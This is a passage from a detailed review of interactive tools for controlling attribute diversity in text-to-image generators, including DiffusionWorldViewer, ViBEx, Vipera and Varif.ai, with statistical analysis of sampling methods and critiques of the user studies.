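Five images are also too few for accurate shares. If a generator draws men 80 per cent of the time, all five images will show men in about a third of attempts, and the chart will then show the default as 100 per cent male. Assigning the target labels at random adds more error. With equal shares as the target, all five images get the same gender label one time in 16, and the five race labels cover fewer than four of the seven groups on average. One participant in the study suggested fixing the labels in advance instead of drawing them at random, which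 would guarantee a three-to-two gender split across five images.

### What users chose and where the images missed

The study had 18 participants, from ten countries according to the paper's text, although its table of participants lists nine. Twelve were students, and four used image generators daily. In sessions of up to an hour, participants described their work, tried two or three prompts without editing, and then used the four settings while thinking aloud.

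Nobody did the same tasks with an ordinary prompt box for comparison, and De Simone and colleagues didn't measure the attribute distribution before and after editing. The study is therefore useful evidence of what people want from such a control, but it can't show how well this one works. Tests of Fair Diffusion did measure a shift, but only for gender in portraits, and Fair Diffusion also pushes images away from the opposite label, which DiffusionWorldViewer doesn't do.

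Every participant hesitated when asked to choose a setting, and several chose differently for different prompts. Five chose the US census shares. One of them had asked for a fashion blogger, found the results too narrow, and wanted the variety seen on the street. Another five chose the absolute setting because they had a particular picture in mind or wanted to show a minority group or themselves. Four couldn't decide between equal shares and the census because they weren't sure whether to show an ideal world or the real one. A participant who tried "A photo of a rapper who's won a grammy" saw a case for equal shares regardless of who had won before: "just because it hasn't happened doesn't mean you shouldn't represent it."

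These answers are a good argument for letting users choose, since people using the same tool wanted different distributions and gave sensible reasons. They are weaker evidence of what most users would do, because the researchers asked everyone to make a choice.

The images often didn't match the chosen demographics. Six participants said the equal or census setting didn't give the mix they expected. Several noticed that people looked worse after editing, and some pictures no longer made sense.

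In one of two case studies, a user who grew up in Kenya asked for images of the CEO of a Silicon Valley start-up and ticked "female", "black" and the two age groups covering 30 to 49. All five new images showed Black people, but only three clearly showed women. The user was still delighted, because getting such pictures through prompts had previously taken many attempts.

In the other, a designer wanted drawings of children doing science experiments. The first five all seemed to show boys. With equal shares, two seemed to show girls, but one child had become an older woman, because the setting equalised age as well as gender and race. Six of the nine age groups are adult, so on average the tool would have pushed about three of the five children towards adulthood. Only one visibly changed, which suggests that many of the pushes for age had little effect. The designer then ticked only the age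 group 3–9, which worked better. But when the designer asked for Black and Southeast Asian children, only two of the five images clearly succeeded, both with Southeast Asian children. In another, the smoke from a beaker turned into a head.

Many participants also found the tool's three attributes too few and asked for control of body type, clothing, emotions, wealth and background. One participant from Kenya asked for a Maasai warrior herding cattle in Nairobi and got a savanna instead of the city skyline. The warrior's gender and race were right, so none of the tool's settings could have corrected the picture. Another participant pointed out that any list of social characteristics would leave something out. Varif.ai later let users name their own attributes.

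### What a face classifier can see

DiffusionWorldViewer offers only the groups that the FairFace classifier recognises. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 photographs of faces and trained the classifier on them. They started from the racial categories of the US Census Bureau, split some of them by appearance, and treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found few pictures of either group. The "US demographics" setting therefore can't include these groups, although the census counts them.

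Three crowd workers labeled each face by looking at the photograph. If all three disagreed, three more labeled it, and the researchers discarded the picture if those three also disagreed. This removed some of the most ambiguous faces from the training data, but the classifier still has to assign every face to one of the seven groups.

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, object that such categories are poorly defined and can't describe people of mixed race. They trained a separate classifier on each of four face datasets, including FairFace, and compared how the classifiers labelled the same faces. The categories had nearly the same names in every dataset, but the classifiers often disagreed about who belonged in them. The classifiers also seemed to have learned stereotypes. For example, among people whom annotators had labelled White, they were most likely to agree about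 those who were blond. *Facing Identity* (2024) adds that automatic labels can conflict with how people see their own gender, and that software can make one view of the face seem objective.

A tool that uses such labels can therefore rate a set as diverse when it contains seven stereotypes. One reply is that a generated person has no identity for the classifier to get wrong. The chart is meant to describe what viewers will see, and viewers also judge by appearance. Khan and Fu themselves cite the argument that racial categories can't be ignored, because people are affected by the race others believe them to be. Without categories, the tool couldn't show a user that all five CEOs look like white men.

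This reply justifies a rough count of appearances, but not limiting what users can ask for. Semantic guidance accepts any concept a user can describe, so the limit comes from the classifier that makes the charts. De Simone and colleagues acknowledge that sorting people this way is reductive, and explain that existing classifiers restricted their choice. But adding more check boxes would not be enough. When Friedrich and colleagues tried non-binary gender instructions, the results were unreliable, probably because the generator itself had learned little beyond "male" and "female".

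The classifier, FairFace, was also inaccurate on generated images, perhaps because it was trained on real photographs. Participants noticed obvious errors in its race labels. Most ignored the charts and judged the pictures by eye. A participant with face blindness couldn't do this as easily and relied more on the labels, so the errors affected that participant most.

### One-sided and demeaning sets

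Users can also use such a control to make a set less varied. One participant feared that people with hostile views of minorities would use the tool to portray them negatively. Another worried that companies would put diverse faces in their advertising without hiring a more diverse workforce. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in their own method, since a user can set the probabilities to exaggerate a bias.

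De Simone and colleagues built a partial safeguard into the relative setting. Its slider runs from the generator's default to equal shares, so a user can't increase a skew. If the default is 80 per cent men, for example, the user can't raise it to 90 per cent.

But a user can choose the absolute setting in the same menu and tick a single group. De Simone and colleagues kept that setting to give users more freedom. The slider also limits only each group's share of the images, while much of the harm comes from what the people in them are doing, so the images from an insulting prompt would still be insulting if every race appeared equally.

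The limit also rules out some reasonable targets. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that an advertisement might deliberately over-represent a group to draw attention to discrimination. A fire service trying to recruit women might want eight out of ten pictures to show women, which the slider would not allow if the default images showed mostly men.

A user can already get a one-sided set by putting one label in the prompt, so the tool mainly makes this easier, which weakens the case for removing the absolute setting. De Simone and colleagues propose checking the prompt for explicitly harmful edits and having the interface suggest a wider range of people, but they didn't build or test either idea.

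### Finding skews that are not on the menu

DiffusionWorldViewer can only chart attributes its designers chose. Two tools from 2025 help users look for other attributes, but neither steers the images towards a target.

*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo et al., 2025) presents a tool, ViBEx, that starts with two groups of 50 images, such as pictures of women and pictures of men. The user types a trait, for example "smiling", and CLIP scores how well the trait fits each image. Within a second or two, a colour shows which group it fits better. The user can also reverse the test by generating five pictures of a smiling person and checking whether they look more like the women or the men.

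Four experts who tried it on Stable Diffusion 3 found that the generator linked "beautiful", "dark skin" and "bright colors" with women, and "happy" with men. An automated system that lists possible biases from the prompt alone covered only half of those the experts found, which is good evidence that looking at the pictures helps.

The researchers then generated new images for 20 of the suspected biases and classified them with FairFace. This confirmed all four biases that the experts had found with the reverse test, but not most of the traits that had seemed typical of women in the original groups. Even if a trait is more common in pictures of women than in pictures of men, the generator may produce mostly men when prompted with only the trait. A user who wants to know what a prompt will produce therefore needs the reverse test.

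CLIP also matched some descriptions to the wrong images. In one test, on a set that contained no dark-skinned people, the best match for "black person" was a dark silhouette. ViBEx shows the images beside their scores, so users can catch such mistakes.

*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) arranges the contents of an image set as a tree, with branches for the foreground and background and for the objects in each. A user can add "gender" under "doctor", or "colour" under "blanket", and list the allowed labels. A language model labels every image, and a bar chart shows the share of images with each label. If the user changes "doctor" to "nurse" in the prompt, Vipera applies the same attributes to the new images so that the user can compare the two distributions. It also suggests attributes that the user may have overlooked.

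Unlike the DiffusionWorldViewer study, the Vipera study compared versions of its tool. Its 24 participants used three versions for 15 minutes each, starting with a plain one that had neither the tree nor the suggestions. They checked more attributes and rated their own performance higher with the full version, but they had already practised on the plain one, which may explain some of the difference. The language model proposed 78 per cent of the attributes they used in the full version. With its help, one participant noticed that every picture was taken from the front, a lack of variety that a demographic chart would not show.

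Many participants also noticed that some of the language model's labels were wrong, but only about half tried to correct them, and many trusted the wrong results. If a steering tool relied on the same labels, these errors would change which images it generated next.

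## Varif.ai: how a user sets the proportions

DiffusionWorldViewer offered three attributes, and its charts showed the target distribution instead of what the new images contained. Varif.ai, which Michelessa and colleagues presented in 2025, lets users name any attribute, set the share of each label with a slider, and see how many of the new images match each label. It changes only the prompts, so it can work with any text-to-image generator.

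### What eight people asked for

The researchers first interviewed eight people for half an hour each. Five worked professionally in art or design, one had a design degree, and two had no design background. Most had never used an image generator. The participants described how they had searched for reference pictures, then tried a plain text box that returned ten images. Each chose a subject, such as a falling monkey, dancing frogs or cockroaches drinking beer in a sewer.

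Participants described variety in terms of attributes such as style (mentioned by five of the eight), colour (five) and background (three). They often had particular labels in mind, and one wanted styles that were "cartoony, dark, cute". Most judged a set of images by how many labels it covered, but the participant looking for manhole pictures needed some labels to appear more often than others. Varif.ai has a slider for every label because a single button for "more variety" would not have met that need.

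Other features also came from the interviews. A designer who had trouble thinking of options wanted suggestions, so the tool uses a language model to provide them. Another participant often went back to an earlier search, so the tool keeps a history of every round. Two people wanted to change several images together, such as by putting the same frog in different places. Varif.ai only partly supports this, because it changes the whole set at once by making new images instead of editing the old ones.

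### One round of the loop

1. The user types a plain prompt and chooses the number of images. The generator makes all of them from that prompt.
2. The user looks through the images and names an attribute that should vary, such as colour. A "Suggest" button asks the language model for ideas.
3. The language model proposes labels that suit the prompt. The user can edit, add or delete them.
4. The software uses CLIP to give each image the closest label.
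5. A histogram shows the share of images with each label. Pointing at a bar highlights the images it counts.
6. The user moves the sliders to the shares they want, or presses "Balance" to make them equal.
7. For each new image, the software draws one label per attribute at random, using the chosen shares as probabilities, and appends the labels to the original prompt.
8. The generator makes a new set, and the software counts the labels again. The user can then adjust the shares, add another attribute or return to an earlier round.

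If a user sets colour to 40 per cent red, 50 per cent green and 10 per cent blue, the prompt for one car image might end with "color red, landscape coastal" and the next with "color green, landscape urban".

Varif.ai uses SDXL-Lightning, a distilled version of SDXL, to make the images and LLaMA-2 to suggest attributes and labels. Ten images take about six seconds on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. Three people who tried larger sets got 100 to 200 images within 90 seconds. Distillation tends to make a generator's output less varied, and Varif.ai directly increases variety only in the attributes on the user's list.

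A Varif.ai slider set to 40 per cent for red cars means that four prompts in ten, on average, ask for a red car, not that every car is slightly red. Sliders in other image tools usually work differently. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), a survey of 51 systems, gives two examples in which a slider changes how strongly a feature appears in a picture. One shifts the numbers that encode the image's style, and the other shifts the generator's own weights.

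The random draw takes place outside the generator, and good evidence supports this approach. In *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) asked HiDream-O1-Image for headshots of people working in medicine. They wanted an equal mix of 16 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and made 1,000 images with each kind of prompt.

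| Prompt | Combinations that appeared |
|---|---|
| Mentions no gender, age or ethnicity | 3 of 16 |
| Tells the generator to pick a combination at random | 5 of 16 |
| Names a combination that software has drawn at random | 16 of 16 |

With the third kind of prompt, 97.4 per cent of the images matched the combination requested. The generator could draw all 16 kinds of person but could not choose evenly among them. Only 21.9 per cent of the images matched when the researchers made the harder request for groups of three people with a specified mix of genders, ages and ethnicities.

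### Ten doctors

Michelessa and colleagues illustrate the loop with the prompt "an image of a kind doctor during a consultation". The user asks for ten images, gets mostly old white men, and adds the attribute "Ethnicity". The language model suggests Caucasian, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle-Eastern. The researchers' standing instructions to the model include the same five labels as an example for the word "person", so the model may have copied them.

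In the first histogram, over 80 per cent of the doctors are labelled Caucasian and the rest Hispanic or Middle-Eastern. That figure must be approximate, because at most eight of the ten images can be Caucasian if the other two labels have at least one each. The user then adds Native American and presses "Balance", which gives each of the six labels a probability of one sixth. The last two columns of the table are invented examples of how the next set might turn out, one with labels drawn at random and the other with fixed numbers.

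| Label | First ten images | Average number in the next ten | A random draw | Fixed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 8 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 1.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Asian | 0 | 1.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle-Eastern | 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Native American | Not listed | 1.7 | 2 | 1 |

The random draw is far more balanced than the first set, but it has no Hispanic doctor. A random draw of this size has about a 73 per cent chance of missing at least one of the six labels, and a 16 per cent chance (5/6 to the power of 10) of missing any particular one.

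"Balance" also sets equal shares only for the labels on the list. For age, the language model proposed child, adolescent, young adult, middle-aged and elderly for a person, but the 30s, 40s, 50s, 60s and 70s for a doctor. A user who balances the doctor list will therefore request no doctors in their twenties. For the attribute "Crowd", the model proposed crowded, empty, busy, vibrant and quiet. Three of these describe a lively place, so equal shares would make about 60 per cent of the pictures lively.

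### Random draws and fixed quotas

When five labels are equally likely, about 48 per cent of sets of ten images lack at least one label. The probability that a particular label is missing from all ten images is 0.8 to the power of 10, or 0.107. Adding this up for the five labels gives 0.54, but that counts sets lacking two or more labels more than once, and correcting for this gives 0.48. For sets of twenty images, the figure is about 6 per cent.

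The table shows how the error shrinks as sets grow. The third column is the standard deviation, which measures how much a label's share typically differs from its target of 20 per cent.

| Images | Chance that at least one of five equal labels is missing | Typical error in a 20% share | Chance that a label set to 10% is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 13 points | 35% |
| 20 | 6% | 9 points | 12% |
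| 50 | Under 0.01% | 6 points | 0.5% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 4 points | Under 0.01% |

The last column matters because three of the eight participants deliberately gave low shares to labels they didn't want, to get a few examples for comparison. In a set of ten images, a label set to 10 per cent will be absent about a third of the time. Pressing "Generate" again doesn't reliably produce the missing label, since it starts a new draw.

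Fixed quotas avoid this. The software multiplies each label's share by the number of images, rounds the results to whole numbers that add up to the number of images, and writes that many prompts for each label. For ten cars split equally among five colours, it writes exactly two prompts per colour. Varif.ai could do this with a small change to step 7.

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, use quotas in a method that steers the images during generation. At each step the software estimates how close every half-formed image is to each label. It then assigns the labels so that the quotas hold and the images need as little pushing as possible. Suppose four faces should become two women and two men, and their scores for "woman" minus those for "man" are 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The software assigns "woman" to the first two. The second face leans slightly towards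 "man", but it is the easiest of the three to change. A tool that works only through prompts can't do this, because it has to choose the labels before any image exists.

Quotas still leave some choices to chance. If a label is set to 5 per cent in a batch of ten images, its quota is half an image, so the software must choose between none and one. For a request for a single image, only a random draw can give each label a chance equal to its set percentage.

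Random draws are also better when the images need to represent a random sample. If five colours are equally common, two randomly drawn cars have the same colour 20 per cent of the time. In a set with exactly two cars of each colour, only 5 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 11 per cent. Jiang and colleagues showed that this shortage of matching pairs can distort a test of face-recognition software. They measured how often the software mistook two generated faces for the same person, which happened mostly when both faces had the same gender, age group and ethnicity. For HiDream's images, a true random sample of 50 faces would give an error rate of 6.4 per cent. Sets that matched the target proportions as closely as possible gave 4.7 per cent, which made the software seem more accurate than it was. Quotas are better for someone choosing among ten pictures of cars, who doesn't need a random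 sample.

Quotas determine the labels in the prompts, but the generator may still draw something else. Even if 97.4 per cent of images match their prompts, all ten in a set will match only about 77 per cent of the time. The method that Jiang and colleagues propose samples a list of labels first, then generates and checks images until it has one for every entry. This takes many attempts when a label is rare. If a generator draws men 90 per cent of the time and the target is an even split, each entry takes 5.6 attempts on average (0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1). Putting the label in the prompt, as Varif.ai does, reduces the number of attempts by making the wanted images more common. Varif.ai counts the labels afterwards but leaves it to the user to act on the count.

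### Green frogs and other problems

The same eight people came back to try the finished tool for half an hour each, mostly on the subjects they had chosen before. They had no other tool to compare it with, and the design already reflected their wishes, so their approval is weak evidence that the tool works well, which the researchers tested separately with 20 new people. These sessions are more useful for showing where the tool went wrong.

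Six of the eight users added attributes one at a time to see what each did. They liked being able to edit the labels, and one animator added "Peppa Pig" and "Looney Tunes" as styles for cockroaches. An artist who wanted a falling monkey in pixel art kept some other styles too, "just to keep options open a little bit".

The clearest failure involved a textile designer who wanted colourful frogs. The designer added the attribute "vibrant colors" and saw too many green frogs. Balancing the labels still left too many, so the designer overcorrected by setting green to a minority share. By the fourth round, the bright colours were in the background instead of on the frogs, and the histogram still showed most of the frogs as green, perhaps because of the grass.

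The histogram alone couldn't have told the designer whether the generator or CLIP was at fault. Suppose a share g of the prompts ask for green, and the tool counts a share e of the other images as green anyway. The green bar will then stand at

g + (1 − g) × e

If the designer wants 20 per cent green frogs and e is 0.1, setting the slider to 20 per cent produces a bar of 28 per cent. Lowering the slider to about 11 per cent brings the bar down to 20. This correction is right if the generator drew green frogs when the prompt specified another colour. But if CLIP labelled those frogs green because of the grass, only about 11 per cent of the frogs are now green, and the chart wrongly shows that the set has reached its target. The designer can tell which error occurred only by looking at the frogs. If e is 0.5, the bar can't fall below 50 per cent even with the slider at zero.

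Other tools that count attributes automatically have the same weakness. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes a way to generate a series of images that matches a user's target for race and gender. It lists two limitations: unreliable classifiers and generators that can't produce some skin tones well.

More specific wording, such as "frog color", might have kept the colours off the background. "Building color" worked for another participant, but Michelessa and colleagues doubt that rewording will always be enough.

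Another participant wanted to remove all buildings from the pictures. Setting a label's slider to zero only keeps that label out of the prompts, so the generator can still draw buildings by default. The researchers suggest that a zero could instead trigger a negative prompt, a separate text describing what the generator should avoid.

### Crowded by day, empty at night

One participant wanted pictures of communal spaces that were "crowded by day but empty at night". Adding the attributes "Crowd" and "Time of the Day" didn't produce them, because Varif.ai samples the label for each attribute separately.

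Suppose the user wants ten pictures, five crowded ones by day and five empty ones at night. Each table cell gives the number of pictures the user wants, followed by the average number Varif.ai would request with both attributes balanced.

| | Crowded | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5 wanted, 2.5 requested | 0 wanted, 2.5 requested | 5 |
| Night | 0 wanted, 2.5 requested | 5 wanted, 2.5 requested | 5 |
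| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The histograms show only the totals, which are the same in both cases. The cells inside the table show the joint distribution, which is the share of the set with each combination of labels. When software draws two labels independently, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On average, half the prompts will therefore describe an empty place by day or a crowded one at night. The chance that all ten describe one of the two wanted combinations is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about one in a thousand.

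The sliders cannot rule out only crowded places at night. The share of these images is the product of the shares for "crowded" and "night", so it is zero only if one of those shares is zero. But setting "crowded" to zero also removes crowded places by day, and setting "night" to zero also removes empty places at night.

Quotas for each attribute don't solve it either. They would guarantee five day scenes and five crowded scenes, but the number of crowded day scenes could still be anything from 0 to 5.

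The gap widens as users add attributes. The target for images of doctors, with two genders, three ethnicities, three settings and two styles, has 36 combinations. Specifying all their shares takes 35 numbers, since the shares add up to 100 per cent. The user sets only six through the four histograms (1 + 2 + 2 + 1), and the rest follow from assuming that the attributes are independent. Independence is often what a user wants, because it avoids showing all the women in a hospital and all the men in an office. It fails when a user wants some combinations and not others.

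For a small case like the communal spaces, the user could merge the two attributes into one called "scene", with the labels "crowded by day" and "empty at night". This should work because Varif.ai accepts labels that users type in, but merging the doctors' attributes would require up to 36 labels. Michelessa and colleagues suggest showing how attributes depend on one another, for instance in a correlation matrix, but warn that this could make the tool too complicated for people without expertise.

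Another solution is to draw the labels in order and let each depend on those before it. The software could first choose day or night with equal probability, then always choose "crowded" for day and "empty" for night. *Mine, Sample, Render* uses this approach but takes the probabilities from a collection of real examples. If most night photographs in the collection show empty places, the software will usually choose "empty" after "night". After several draws, few examples may match every label chosen so far. The software then ignores the labels that are least useful for predicting the next one until enough examples match the rest.

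The researchers first tested this on written weather reports for ten cities. When a language model generated reports without being given the weather, they covered 21 per cent of the combinations of temperature, sky, wind and precipitation that occurred in a later year. The software then found patterns in 300 sample reports that a language model had written from real weather records. New reports using combinations drawn from those patterns covered 68 per cent.

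For images, the software drew attributes from a collection of everyday photographs, and a language model turned them into prompts. The Vendi score of ten images from GPT Image 2 rose from 2.16 to 6.73. It reached only 4.32 when a language model was instead asked to write ten different prompts at once. Neither test included independent draws for comparison, so the gains don't show how much the dependencies between attributes contributed. The method also reproduces the collection's proportions, so someone who wants different ones would have to change the probabilities.

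Generators also link attributes on their own, regardless of how the software draws the labels. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues used an existing method to balance eight attributes, one at a time, in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of people in 26 occupations. Balancing one attribute made another less balanced in over 29 per cent of cases. They also found that asking for ethnically diverse athletes reduced gender diversity, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. A Varif.ai user who balanced only the athletes' ethnicity could get the same result.

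To limit such effects, Shukla and colleagues built InterMit. The user sets a target for each attribute and a weight for how much it matters. The tool estimates how correcting each attribute would affect all the others, corrects the one that would most improve the weighted total, and repeats until the set is close enough to the targets.

Side effects can also be welcome. One of the eight participants in the Varif.ai sessions was making an advertisement showing friends travelling in Scotland, and found that varying the weather made the landscapes more varied too. The participant noticed this by looking at the pictures. A histogram for weather wouldn't have shown the change in landscapes, and Varif.ai measures only the attributes a user has added.

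## Varif.ai: what the controlled study found

To test whether the sliders make image sets more varied, Michelessa and colleagues recruited 20 new people, aged 21 to 33, through a university mailing list and personal contacts. Nine had never used an image generator, and eleven had used one only a few times. Each joined a one-hour video call, shared their screen and talked through what they were doing.

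### Four tasks in forty minutes

The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three scenarios. A children's illustrator needed pictures of doctors, a teacher wanted to show pupils the variety of birds, and a car enthusiast was looking for a poster or wallpaper. After a five-minute tutorial, everyone did four tasks:

1. Make varied images for the scenario with a plain text box.
2. Do the same with Varif.ai. Half the time this task came first, to even out the effect of practice.
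3. Use Varif.ai to vary attributes that the researchers named. For doctors these were gender, race, environment and image style.
4. Use Varif.ai to match exact shares.

The text box was Varif.ai's own interface without the attribute panel, so both versions used the same generator.

The target for cars was photorealistic images only, with equal shares of blue, red, yellow, green and purple cars; 40% in sunny weather and 20% each in snowy, cloudy and rainy weather; and 75% in the city and 25% in the countryside. Matching this exactly takes at least 20 images, the most that the main experiment allowed, with four cars of each colour, eight in sunshine and fifteen in the city. The doctors' target needs 60 images, so nobody in that group could match it exactly. The birds' target mistakenly has shares for size that add up to 80% or 90%, depending on how they are read.

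### Span with and without the sliders

The table gives the average results. Span is roughly the radius of the cloud of CLIP embeddings, and distribution match compares the images with the exact target.

| Task | Span | Minutes | Rounds | Distribution match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images from the first prompt | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| Text box, open goal | 0.45 | 6.3 | 3.5 | – |
| Varif.ai, open goal | 0.65 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.73 |
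| Varif.ai, attributes named | 0.80 | 8.2 | – | 0.74 |
| Varif.ai, exact target | 0.71 | 6.9 | – | 0.79 |

Participants increased the span of the untouched images by 0.10 with the text box and by 0.30 with Varif.ai. If the embeddings have length 1, as is usual with CLIP, and the images lie about equally far from their mean, the average cosine similarity between two images was about 0.88 in the untouched sets, 0.79 with the text box and 0.57 with Varif.ai. The difference between the two tools is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), and every participant preferred Varif.ai for this task.

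The text box has a built-in disadvantage because it sends the same words for every image. The paper's appendix shows how people struggled with this. One participant started with "bird", later asked for ten posters of different species for a classroom, and ended with "white rainforest bird", a narrower request than the first. Another wrote "Asian OR Caucasian OR African AND old OR young AND doctor". The participants were beginners, and the tutorial taught them Varif.ai's controls, so people with more practice might have done better with the text box.

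To measure span more precisely, the researchers generated more images from each person's settings, bringing the total to 50 per person, and used a stronger CLIP model than the one in the tool. A few odd pictures can still raise the score. The researchers report no measure of image quality or prompt alignment, so a picture that no longer shows what the user asked for would count as extra variety.

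Span also doesn't show what varied. Albuquerque and colleagues found that one set of image embeddings was good at detecting near-copies but poor at judging sets in which the background changed and the animal stayed the same. The rise from 0.45 to 0.65 is therefore good evidence that Varif.ai reduced repetition, but weaker evidence that the doctors, birds and cars themselves became more varied. One participant who had worked on birds did notice "a lot more variety of birds and backgrounds".

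The study found no significant difference between the three scenarios, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit is general. But each scenario had only about seven of the 20 participants, and a study that small could easily miss a real difference.

The study used SDXL-Lightning, a generator from 2024, so the exact scores probably don't apply to current generators. Khanuja and colleagues scored generators from 0 to 1 on how much their images varied by default in the attributes users asked about. The newer Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein scored 0.12 and 0.14, while two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.20 and 0.21. Images from the two newer generators also matched their prompts better. A tool like Varif.ai might therefore help more today, because images made without it would be more alike and the generator would be more likely to draw the labels added to the prompt.

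### Ten minutes instead of six

People spent 10.2 minutes on the open goal with Varif.ai and 6.3 with the text box, but the difference (p = 0.019) did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01. Michelessa and colleagues interpret the extra time as engagement, reasoning that people keep exploring when inspired and stop when frustrated. Some participants gave up early with the text box, including one who kept getting images of crowds of doctors.

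The number of rounds was nearly the same with both tools. Dividing the average time by the average number of rounds gives about 2.8 minutes per round with Varif.ai and 1.8 with the text box. People may have spent the extra minute absorbed in exploring, or just naming attributes, checking labels and moving sliders. They had plenty to set up, since they added almost four attributes each on average.

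*Directed Diversity*, an earlier study that shares an author with this one, asked people to write one idea per prompt and counted a longer time as lower fluency, not greater engagement. The tasks differ, and choosing among pictures may reward patience more than writing a single message does. But the engagement reading also fits poorly with the later tasks, where the average time fell to 8.2 and then 6.9 minutes, because it would imply that people lost interest as their goals became clearer. Practice is a simpler explanation, which the Varif.ai researchers also mention, although these falls were not statistically significant. Asking participants how interested they were and how much effort the task took would have been a better test of engagement.

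### What people chose to vary

The average span rose from 0.66 with the open goal to 0.80 when the researchers named the attributes (p = 0.009). The paper gives the open-goal figure as 0.65 in its comparison with the text box. People didn't vary more attributes when these were named (the average went from 3.9 to 3.6), so the gain must have come from varying different ones or from using the tool better.

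Both explanations are plausible. When people chose their own attributes for images of doctors, they mostly picked social ones such as gender and race. The researchers' list added environment and image style, which change the whole picture and so probably move its embedding further. One participant said they hadn't thought of changing the background. But everyone did the task with the list after the open one, so they had also had more practice. The researchers had a good reason to fix the order, since seeing the list first would have given people ideas for the open task, but it means the study can't separate the effect of the list from that of practice.

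With the exact target, the span fell back to 0.71, which was not significantly different from the span under the open goal. This is expected because the car and bird targets allowed only photographs and several shares were uneven. Images can become less varied as they get closer to what a user wants, so span is a poor measure of success once the user has a target.

Some people had trouble naming an attribute. One wanted "cars, trucks, sports cars, but I don't know how to say that", and needed a word something like "type". The "Suggest" button might have helped, but people in the earlier sessions hadn't used it, even when they were short of ideas.

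Once people had an attribute, they kept 86 per cent of the labels the language model suggested in the first two Varif.ai tasks. Its suggestions therefore determined much of what counted as "varied", including which labels were missing. When given exact targets, people kept only 57 per cent, because the instructions specified the labels. One participant couldn't get suitable suggestions for types of bird and eventually typed in the labels one by one.

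Two participants generating images of doctors gave stereotypical labels less than an equal share to compensate for the usual pictures. They could not have done this with a tool that offered only equal shares.

### How much closer to the target?

Images from the exact-target task had an average distribution match of 0.79, compared with 0.74 when people knew only the attributes and 0.73 with the open goal. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). But people hadn't seen the target in the two earlier tasks, so those images were scored against shares that nobody was trying to reach. The result shows that people using Varif.ai get closer to a target when they know what it is, which is a reasonable check that the sliders work. It doesn't show that sliders are better than any other method, because nobody tried to reach the exact target with the text box.

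It's also hard to say how good 0.79 is. Michelessa and colleagues describe the score as an inverse of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, but neither the paper's text nor its appendix gives the formula. In a later test with five labels and equal shares as the target, two automatic methods averaged 0.37 for doctors. If D is the divergence of the images from the target, in nats, that average rules out both 1/D and 1/(1 + D), because D can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61, which keeps the first above 0.62 and the second above 0.38. Swapping the two distributions would remove these limits, but would make D infinite whenever a label was missing from the images.

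A formula that fits is exp(−D), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 for a very poor one. If the study used it, the small gain is easy to explain. The table shows how a set of car images would score if the user knew which attributes to vary but not the target distribution, and got equal shares of every label.

| Attribute | Target | Equal shares | Score, exp(−D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20% for each of five | 20% for each of five | 1.00 |
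| Weather | 40% sunny, 20% for each of three others | 25% for each of four | 0.95 |
| Setting | 75% city, 25% countryside | 50% each | 0.87 |

The average is 0.94, so learning the target could add only 0.06. The same calculation for the doctors gives 0.93. The observed gain of 0.05 is therefore close to the most one could expect from people who had already balanced the right attributes. Targets further from equal shares, such as 90 per cent purple cars, would have been a much harder test of the sliders.

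However, the scores in the study are all well below 0.94, and the random draw explains only part of the shortfall. With five equal labels and 20 images, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.1, which would give a score of about 0.9. The rest could come from images that didn't match their prompts, labelling mistakes or people who didn't set every slider correctly. The paper doesn't specify how the researchers labelled the images for this score, so the size of each error is unclear.

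### Automatic prompts

Michelessa and colleagues also compared Varif.ai with GPT-4o and Promptist, two language models that work without a user. Promptist is trained to rewrite prompts for image generators. For each scenario, they asked both models to "provide diverse prompts to generate images of" the subject, and fed 50 of the resulting prompts to the same SDXL-Lightning generator.

The automatic prompts gave a larger span than most participants achieved with Varif.ai. A few participants did better with doctors and birds, and the best participant with cars came close. Each automatic result is a single measurement, so another run might have given a higher or lower span. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the comparison used 20 or 50 images. Still, someone who only wants more variety could apparently get it by giving a language model one sentence, without spending ten minutes on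 attributes and sliders.

To test whether Varif.ai gives people the variety they want, the researchers took the three attributes that participants had most often chosen in each scenario. A language model supplied five labels for each attribute, and the target was an equal share of images for each label. The first author then labelled the images by hand. Varif.ai matched these targets better than the automatic prompts did, most clearly for cars and doctors. The automatic prompts did worst on doctors, with an average of 0.37.

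Varif.ai received the attributes to vary, the labels to use and the shares to aim for, while GPT-4o and Promptist received none of these. GPT-4o could have written 50 prompts with doctors in different rooms, doing different jobs and drawn in different styles, and still have scored badly because it had not balanced their ages. The test shows that general variety seldom matches a particular person's wishes by chance, but not that a language model is worse than a set of sliders at following those wishes.

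The choice of labels may also have lowered the scores. If the researchers used exp(−D), a score of 0.37 against five equal labels means the doctors were about as varied as a set split evenly between 1.9 labels. Gender was probably one of the three attributes for doctors. With five gender labels, an even split between men and women would score only 0.4, though many users would be happy with it.

A fairer comparison would have put the attributes, labels and shares into the instruction to GPT-4o. Khanuja and colleagues later found that language models make images more varied in an attribute when the request names it, but did not test whether the images matched chosen shares.

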